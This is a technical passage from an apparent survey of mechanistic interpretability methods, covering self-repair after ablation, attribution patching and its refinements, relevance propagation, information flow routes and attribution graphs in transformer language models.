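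$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

which came to 76.9% on a large sample of web text. That is unusually strong support for an account of a single head, because it covers ordinary text as well as one task. It leaves open when the head suppresses a token strongly and when only weakly.

On the names task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured each later head's share of the repair by dividing the increase in its contribution by the total increase. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39%. When the name movers write "Mary", the suppressing heads attend more to that name and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend less to it and so copy it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the copying.

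It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Most of them must respond mainly to something in the name movers' output other than the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary". When the researchers left that part out of the ablation's effect on the backup heads' queries, most of the backup heads responded much as before.

### Why a network would repair itself

Surprisingly, networks can recover from damage that never occurs when people use them. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause, cannot be necessary, because the Chinchilla model recovers and was trained without it. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues offer an untested conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

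Much of the repair may be a side effect of mechanisms that are useful in the intact network. Normalisation was not designed for repair, and copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text. Copy suppression may also keep the model from being overconfident, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether the head formed to limit overconfidence or to correct naive copying by earlier layers, but neither explanation requires training to have prepared the model for missing parts.

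Rushing and Nanda consider a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which treats the residual stream as a draft of the prediction that each layer refines. Several heads may then be able to make the same improvement to the draft. Once one head has made it, later heads don't need to repeat it, but if an ablation removes the first head, the next can make the improvement instead.

Some evidence supports this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, and they begin to do so on the names task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. One head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when researchers add its own output to its input, as if that output were no longer needed. But Rushing and Nanda noticed that later layers do not seem to make up for removing previous-token heads and induction heads, and circuits such as the one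 for the names task depend on heads passing information to one another in a set order. The hypothesis therefore seems more plausible for heads that write the answer than for heads that prepare it.

### Suppression that is already there

Ahmad and colleagues found a gradual response in the names circuit that is present before any ablation. They argue that this response explains compensation in general, at least outside normalisation. They also tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect of a statement's truth on the model's verdict.

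The team then chose later neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", and changed the main neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite. Of 81 such components that could receive the signal, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. Of these, 52 worked against the main neurons and 16 worked with them, although this ratio depends on how the team chose the candidates. On true statements, one Gemma neuron normally lowered the score for the right verdict by 1.42, but raised it by 0.47 when the team set the main neurons to their values for the matching false statement.

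The straight line also suggests why repair looks so noisy. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its value on the opposite statement minus its normal value. Replacing its output with $v$ leaves the signal at

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

on the same scale as in the names circuit, from 1 for the normal signal to −1 for the reversed one. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which is a reversed signal twice as strong as the false statement itself would produce. If the values are 3 and 2, zero ablation gives $\lambda = -5$. An experimenter who believes she is deleting the same neuron on every prompt may therefore be reversing its signal by very different amounts, and the later components will respond by different amounts too.

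In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues audited, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components they examined most closely. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped one natural value for another, or went beyond it, instead of deleting a contribution. They accept that deletion tends to shorten the stream and that normalisation then matters. Their evidence comes from one task, a one-word verdict, and from components with recognisable links to truth and falsity. It strongly supports standing suppression on that task, but does not show that every model lacks backups that switch on only when something is missing.

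Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two contributions have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and MLP layers did most of the correcting.

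Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed it completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, especially in the early layers, which looks like self-repair. They could not tell whether the same mechanism was responsible, because complete removal also takes the model outside its normal range.

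The correction develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. But the team did not find it in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first noticed self-repair, so it cannot explain all cases of self-repair. They suggest that dropout may explain its absence there, which would be almost the opposite of the role that Wang and colleagues proposed for dropout.

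Two smaller results concern what triggers compensation and whether training can increase it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance, which is evidence against treating all repair as a general reaction to damage. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of name mover head 9.9 grew steadily and then shifted abruptly as researchers fine-tuned the model on the names task. They measured repair in logits, so part of the growth may come from the head itself contributing more.

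### Who gets the credit

McGrath and colleagues leave open whether credit belongs to the layer that produced the answer or to the layers that would have made up for its absence. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's work on actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, may help.

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. A component with a perfect backup fails this test even if the backup did nothing in the normal run. Halpern's approach allows some of the other variables to stay at the values they actually had while the suspected cause changes. Applied to the small network, where P outputs 2 and the total output is 1, it gives several possible answers when P's output becomes zero:

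| Held at its normal value | Output without P | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Backup Q | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor R | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Both Q and R | −1 | 2 |

The first row is P's total effect and the last is its direct effect. There is a good argument for using the second row to assign credit. It holds the idle backup Q fixed but lets the suppressor R respond, which gives P a score of 1, the same as the network's output. R was active in the normal run and cancelled half of P's contribution because P was there, so crediting P with the full 2 would count a contribution that never reached the output.

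Halpern's approach helps to decide whether P was a cause, but it does not show that this drop is the right measure of how much P mattered. It also requires the researcher to know which components are backups and which are suppressors, which is easy in a network of three parts but difficult in a language model. The Gemma neuron that normally opposed the right verdict behaved like R, but after the main neurons changed, it supported that verdict, like Q. Holding it at its normal value would credit the main neurons with a contribution that it had been cancelling. If it were allowed to respond, its new support would lower the main neurons' measured importance, even though it gave no such support before they changed.

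## Estimating thousands of ablations from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component it scores. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but not for smaller components, such as neurons, in a larger model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one by one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

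Attribution patching estimates the results of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda recommends it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find candidates, which a researcher can then test by actually patching them.

### One backward pass for every patch

Let $F$ be the output measure, $a$ a component's activation in the run that the researcher alters, and $a'$ its activation in the run on the contrasting prompt. The estimated effect of the patch is

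$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. This is the first-order estimate that Michel and colleagues used for removing heads, with $a'$ in place of zero. One forward pass gives $a$ for every component, the other gives $a'$, and the backward pass gives all the gradients.

Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, making attribution patching about 30,000 times faster. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch separate positions only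 for the important heads.

He compared the estimates with true patching in GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts from the names task that differ only in who gives the object. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of most whole layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. They recovered the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

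The straight-line estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large one. Normalisation adds to the error. Suppose a network only scales a vector to length 1, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The true output is (0, 1), but the straight-line estimate is (1, 1). Nanda recommends holding the scaling factor fixed, which correctly gives (0, 1) here. But if the patch replaces (1, 0) with (1.1, 0), the ordinary estimate is exact, while fixing the factor gives (1.1, 0) instead of (1, 0). Kramár and colleagues, who analysed this case, conclude that fixing the factor is likely to help with patches to the whole stream but generally not with small ones.

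Nanda suspects a different cause for the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. The embeddings take one of about 50,000 separate values instead of varying smoothly, so the slope at one value is a poor guide to the slope at another.

Because the estimate is linear, the scores of the heads in one attention layer add up to the layer's score. True patching effects may not add up, because two heads may compensate for each other or depend on each other, and attribution patching cannot detect these interactions. Researchers also cannot add the scores of heads in different layers, because the earlier head's score already includes its influence on the later one.

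### Averaging the slope

In the small network of P, Q and R, the gradient estimate for removing P was a drop of 1, four times the true drop of 0.25. The gradient is 0.5 per unit of $p$ because the suppressor R cancels half of P's contribution.

A researcher could also start from a run in which P outputs 0 and restore it to 2, which raises the output by 0.25. At $p = 0$ the backup Q is also active and cancels another 0.5 per unit, so the slope is zero and P seems to have no effect. The table splits both estimates for the change from 2 to 0 by the route that P's influence takes.

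| Route | True change | Slope at $p = 2$ | Slope at $p = 0$ | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Through R | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Through Q | +0.75 | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |
| All routes | −0.25 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

All the error comes from Q, whose response is nonlinear. The estimate of −1 is wrong as a total effect, but it equals the drop when only Q is held at its normal value, which is arguably the better measure of credit. Nanda notices something similar in GPT-2 small, where the estimate can flag a head as important even when backup heads fully compensate for its loss. He regards this as partly an advantage, but it is not a dependable one, since the slope at $p = 0$ misses P completely.

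The last column uses the average slope over the whole way from 2 to 0. The slope is 0.5 until $p$ reaches 1.5 and zero from there on, so the average is 0.125 and the estimated change is −2 × 0.125 = −0.25. In general,

$$F(a') - F(a) = (a' - a)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + t(a' - a)} dt$$

which is exact as long as the function has no jumps. This is the method of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few evenly spaced points. In the small network, the five points 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8 give an average slope of 0.1 and an estimated drop of 0.2.

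Integrated gradients give an exact result only if one component moves along its line while nothing upstream changes. Each point on the line requires a forward and a backward pass, so scoring a single component this way takes more compute than patching it. The method saves time only when many components move together in the same few runs, and each component's score is then an approximation again.

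### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching ranks far too low and found two common causes. The first is the softmax function that turns a head's query and keys into attention weights. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the query or key barely affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch can change the query or key enough to move the attention to another token.

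For example, if only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ depends on how well the key matches the query compared with the other keys. If a patch lowers $s$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only about 0.0025, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.02.

The repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. If $w$ are the head's attention weights before the patch and $w'$ the weights after it, the estimate becomes

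$$(w' - w)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}$$

For queries, this means combining the queries from one run with the keys from the other. Keys are harder because each key affects the attention at every later position, and recalculating all the attention weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. If one token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, every other weight is halved. The whole repair then takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On a prompt asking for a city's country, the repair accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components in Pythia-12B.

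### Effects that cancel

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. In the small network, restoring P from 0 to 2 has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1.75. The slope at $p = 0$ gives an indirect effect of −2, which is only a seventh too large but makes the estimated total zero instead of 0.25. Self-repair creates this kind of near-cancellation.

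The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big|$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but blocking the component's own layer always gives zero, so GradDrop divides by $L - 1$. Suppose P, Q and R form three layers and the run starts at $p = 0$. Blocking Q or R gives an estimate of 1, and blocking P gives 0, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1. GradDrop detects P, although the score is four times the true effect. Starting from $p = 2$, the three estimates are 1, 2 and 0, and the score rises from 1 to 1.5, further from the true effect. GradDrop makes a researcher less likely to overlook a component, but it exaggerates some scores.

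Kramár and colleagues supported the explanation that cancellation was the cause by examining the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking GradDrop improved most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

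### What the estimates save

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At each token position, they scored neurons in some experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in others. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects, patching components one at a time from the top of each method's ranking. A score that is too high wastes one patch, but a component whose score is too low may be so far down the list that nobody ever patches it.

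They compared the gradient methods with patching in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks of components and then splitting up the blocks with large effects. Ordinary attribution patching found the important components with fewer passes than any of these, and AtP\* improved on it further. Only a small minority of the important components remained far down the AtP\* ranking. The gradient methods did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages from The Pile, so they do not seem to need carefully matched prompts.

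GradDrop accounts for most of the initial computation. Reusing intermediate results can reduce its $L$ backward passes to the equivalent of $(L + 1)/2$, or 18.5 for a model with 36 layers. That is much less computation than thousands of patches require, but it is wasted if no effects cancel. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair when scoring attention components, and neither repair when scoring neurons.

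They also propose a check for components that have not been patched individually. It patches many random subsets of components and compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that do not. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking has missed. The check assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is false for a component and its backup. If each component enters a subset with probability $p$, then under a simple model of interactions, the bias in a component's estimated effect is $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. They set $p$ to 1% and 3%.

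These experiments tested rankings, not the sizes of the estimated effects. They also used the total effect under activation patching as the ground truth, so a component with a perfect backup counts as unimportant. On the names task, AtP\* did noticeably worse when the patches restored components instead of corrupting them. The team had no satisfactory explanation, though the small network shows that the direction of patching can matter.

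### Scoring connections

Gradients save even more when a researcher wants to score connections instead of components. Patching each of the 32,491 connections in Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2 small would take at least one run. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the gradient estimate is

$$(r_u' - r_u)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}$$

where $r_u$ is what $u$ adds to the residual stream, $r_u'$ is what it adds on the contrasting prompt, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The first factor depends only on $u$ and the second only on $v$. The same two forward passes and one backward pass therefore supply everything, and each connection takes one further inner product. The number of inner products grows with the square of the number of components, so this step can dominate the cost when the components are single neurons.

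In the small network, the three routes in the table are the three connections from P. Scoring them separately at $p = 0$ gives one score of −2 and two of +1, which makes the cancellation visible, so Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their version for connections. They keep the repair for attention and add a similar one for neurons, which recalculates the receiving neuron's output exactly before applying the gradient. Applied to Q, this gives +0.75 instead of 0, which makes the total correct.

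The basic method is edge attribution patching. In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy combined it with ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by testing connections one at a time. According to Kramár and colleagues, the method helped find circuits automatically, and the results agreed with earlier work done by hand.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov added integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They moved the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps, ran the model at each step, and averaged the gradients. The same runs were enough to score every connection. The resulting circuits were more faithful than those from the single gradient, even though both overlapped heavily with circuits already found by intervention. A circuit can therefore contain mostly the expected components and still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

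### Gradients on attention weights in translation models

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used gradients to predict the effect of strengthening a head's attention, rather than removing its output. They studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. To translate the English "it" into German, for example, a model must know the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" refers to. They gave each model several translations that differed in one word and counted the model as correct if it assigned the highest probability to the right one.

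The intervention directs 99% of a head's attention from one token to another chosen token, such as the noun, and divides the remaining 1% among the other tokens in their original proportions. The head's score for this relation is the resulting change in the model's accuracy. This score measures how much the head could help if it attended more to the right token, which may have little to do with how much it contributes now.

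EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, so testing ten relations for each head takes 13,440 evaluations, or 5,824 GPU hours on a single dataset. Maka and colleagues instead sent the gradient of a loss back to the attention weights. If $P_{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the right word and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ that of the most probable wrong one, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ P_{\text{wrong}} - P_{\text{right}})$$

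They ranked each head-relation pair by how fast this loss would fall as attention increased, averaged over the dataset, and tested only the top 3% by intervention. This took 175 GPU hours. The gradient stops at the attention weights and does not pass back through the softmax, so softmax saturation does not distort it, as in Kramár and colleagues' fix.

To check the ranking, they applied the intervention to every pair in three smaller models, and to five relations in EuroLLM 9B. Across seven combinations of model and test data, the gradient ranked the pairs that clearly raised accuracy with an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 would mean that all these pairs came first. With the usual training loss, which uses only the probability of the right word, the average precision was below 0.04 in six of the seven. Evidently, an intervention can make the right word more probable without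 making it more probable than the alternatives.

The gradient was much worse at predicting the size of the change. In the six combinations that used EuroLLM or Qwen models, its correlation with the change in accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.42 across all pairs, and between 0.62 and 0.88 among the pairs that raised accuracy. The higher figures are of limited use because a researcher doesn't know in advance which pairs will raise accuracy.

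The gradient probably fails to predict harm for two reasons. First, as Maka and colleagues point out, forcing a head to attend to one token takes attention away from another that it may need. Second, the loss is zero whenever the model already chooses the right word, so these examples do not affect the gradient, even though accuracy can fall only on them.

The team also calculated gradients with the attention of three heads set to values from 0.01 to 0.99. On individual examples, the gradient often changed sign within this range, but the average over the dataset changed steadily. Averaging over examples therefore seems to smooth out some of the irregularities that integrated gradients smooth out by averaging along a line.

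They then applied the method to combinations of four models, four target languages and four kinds of context-dependent word, which the paper's abstract describes as 50 phenomena. In the 18 that concern formality or inflection, the changes in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the others, some heads raised accuracy when forced to attend to several relations, sometimes in more than one language. Many heads that already attended strongly to a relevant token did not raise accuracy when forced to attend to it more. When the researchers reduced this attention almost to zero in two of these heads, accuracy did not fall significantly, probably because other heads carried the same information.

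The method also worked on the names task. EuroLLM 1.7B chooses the right name 99.9% of the time, so a loss that counts only mistakes would have been almost useless. The researchers instead used the difference in log probability between the two names, and the gradient correlated with the measured change in this difference at 0.67.

Finally, they trained four of the high-scoring pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to the chosen token, to see whether the gain would remain without forcing the attention. Accuracy on the German pronoun test was initially 83.1%. Training one pair raised it by 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.8 points from forcing the attention. Training another raised it by only 1 point, compared with 3.6 from forcing the attention.

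## Passing credit backwards through the network

Gradient methods estimate how the output would change if a component changed. Relevance propagation instead divides the network's actual output among the components, working backwards from the last layer. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. Voita and colleagues later adapted it to transformers to decide which heads of their translation models to examine most closely.

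### Dividing up a logit

Suppose that unit $j$ adds up the weighted activations of the units below it and has relevance $R_j$. Each lower unit $i$, with activation $a_i$ and connection weight $w_{ij}$, gets a share of $R_j$ in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The researcher sets the relevance of the output to the logit or logit difference under study and applies the rule backwards, layer by layer. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in shares that add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same in every layer. The process can stop at any layer, and Voita and colleagues stopped at the encoder layer whose heads they were scoring.

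In the small network of P, Q and R, the first step gives each component its direct contribution, which is 2 for P, 0 for Q and −1 for R. R computes its output from P alone, so its −1 passes back to P, leaving P with 2 − 1 = 1. This score equals the drop in the network's output when P is deleted, R's output changes in response and the backup Q stays at zero.

Relevance adds up to the network's output only if constants count as sources of it. If P outputs 1 instead of 2, Q is active and computes 0.75 − 0.5p, and the network outputs 0.75. P then gets 1 directly, −0.5 through R and −0.5 through Q, for a total of zero. The constant inside Q gets the whole 0.75.

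Shares can also become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9, the unit's value is 1, and the inputs get 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which shrinks the shares but loses some relevance. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. For example, doubling the 10 changes the shares to about 1.8 and −0.8.

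### Products, normalisation and softmax

For linear layers without constants, the rule gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient, so one backward pass is enough. Transformers also contain three operations where this shortcut changes the total credit.

The MLP layers of many recent models multiply two vectors entry by entry, which makes activation times gradient count credit twice. If such a layer multiplies 3 by 4, the gradient with respect to each number is the other number, so each number gets a credit of 12. The two credits add up to 24, twice the product. Halving each credit corrects this.

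With activation times gradient, the total relevance becomes zero when it is passed back through a normalisation step. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). For the first entry, 0.6, the method assigns 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. The total is zero for every vector because scaling all the entries by the same positive factor doesn't change the normalised vector. Treating the length as a constant assigns the whole 0.6 to the 3.

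The softmax function in an attention head also loses relevance. If a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, the first token gets an attention weight of 0.88. Multiplying the scores by their gradients accounts for only 0.21 of that 0.88, and for none of the weight when the two scores are equal. The usual remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants. The head then only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers, which preserves the total relevance, but no relevance reaches the queries and keys that determine where the head attends.

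In 2022, Ali and colleagues introduced the approach of treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions used special rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLP layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues developed a fuller set of rules in *AttnLRP* (2024). *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of AttnLRP to score the inputs of forecasting models. This method computes a gradient in one backward pass, with modified rules at attention layers, normalisation and other nonlinear functions, and multiplies the result by the input. The final score is the average absolute relevance over the data, much like Michel's gradient score for heads.

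### Relevance in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined these rules with attribution patching. They kept the change in a component's activation from $a$ to $a'$, but replaced the gradient with $\rho$, the factor by which relevance propagation multiplies the activation to get its relevance. The estimated effect of a patch is

$$(a' - a)^\top \rho$$

Passing credit backwards takes no more forward and backward passes than attribution patching. The rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, and when two values are multiplied, they split the credit equally between them. They also replace the slope of a neuron's activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input.

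A single neuron shows why the ratio can work better than the slope. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, reaches its lowest value of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, where its slope is zero. A patch that raises the input from there to 0 raises the output by 0.17. Using the slope gives a predicted change of zero, while using the ratio of output to input, about 0.23, gives the correct change of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. The ratio is always exact for a change to zero, because GELU outputs zero at zero. For other changes it is an approximation and can be worse than the slope.

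Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, with the two names swapped within each pair. In eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the new method agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

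These large gains occur where Nanda had found gradient estimates least reliable in GPT-2 small. But the comparison covers one task with a few sentence templates, and a few large effects can produce a high correlation even if the estimates for the other components are poor. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the method found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, without the extra passes.

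The new rules do not solve the problem of inactive backups. When P outputs 2, Q's ratio is zero, just like its slope, so the estimated effect of removing P is as far off as before.

### Keeping only the strongest routes

Relevance propagation gives every component a share of the credit, however small. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace back only the contributions above a chosen threshold. They split the residual stream at the top of the network into the vectors summed to form it, keep those above the threshold, move down to the streams those came from, and repeat. An attention layer contributes a separate vector for each pair of head and source token, with attention weights and normalisation again held constant.

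If a stream $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ depends on how close it lies to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 4). The first two each have a proximity of 4, so each gets half of the importance. The third points away from the sum, so it gets zero importance.

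So a component that mainly opposes the rest of the stream can drop out of the graph, however much it lowers the output. A contribution that overshoots the sum also loses credit. In the small network, P contributes 2 to a sum of 1, so its proximity is zero. Q and R also have a proximity of zero, which leaves no credit to divide. A real stream with hundreds of entries is unlikely to produce this result, but the example shows that a component's proximity to the sum can differ from its effect on the answer.

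On the names task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of the heads Wang and colleagues had found, plus several heads that were active on almost every prompt. Those general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three unrelated names. Previous-token heads mattered equally for both kinds of prompt, so a patching study that only measures differences could easily miss them. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, which relies on patching.

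Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the contrasting prompt. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads active on those prompts, because the model still has to avoid "00". The heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00. This is a fair warning, but their measure counts only how often a head passes the threshold, not what it writes. A head could be equally active on both prompts and still promote different years, which patching would detect.

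*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used information flow routes alongside path patching. It reports that the routes don't need matched pairs of prompts but tend to produce larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

### Building an attribution graph

Whole heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, so a route through them may explain little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead traced connections between learned features. The Anthropic team first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

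Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with 10 million features, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. This was too inaccurate for explaining individual answers, so they built a corrected version for each prompt. They added back the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs as a constant, and froze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original model, though it may do so by a different mechanism.

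The graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors that the correction adds back, and the likely next tokens. To compute the edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, let $a_s$ be the activation of $s$, $d_s^\ell$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the vector with which $t$ reads the stream. Between the two features, what $s$ writes either stays in the stream at its own position or moves through attention heads. With frozen weights, a head only multiplies a vector by a fixed number and a fixed matrix. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all these routes from layer $\ell$ to $t$, and the edge weight is

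$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_\ell (e_t)^\top J_\ell\, d_s^\ell$$

Everything in the formula except $a_s$ is fixed for the prompt, so doubling the activation of $s$ doubles the edge. The edges into $t$ add up to its input, apart from constants, and the only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether $t$ is active. Without the freezing, the effect of $s$ would depend on the activations of all the other features, and there would be no unique way to divide the input of $t$ among them. One backward pass from $t$, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors, gives all the edges into $t$.

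Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and "N". The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's initial in its place in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the activations of one word's features, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

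Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs simpler but can hide steps. With cross-layer transcoders, the average path from an input token to the output had a length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. If the model strengthens the signal step by step, the shorter graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

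### Explaining where heads attend

When attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model found that earlier word.

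Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step a few months later. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key, both of which are linear functions of the residual stream. Let the stream at the query position be a sum of features $\sum_i a_i u_i$, the stream at the key position a sum $\sum_j b_j v_j$, and $W$ the head's combined query and key matrix. Then

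$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)^\top W \Big(\sum_j b_j v_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\, u_i^\top W v_j$$

plus terms for constants and errors. Every pair of features, one from each position, therefore gets a definite share of the score.

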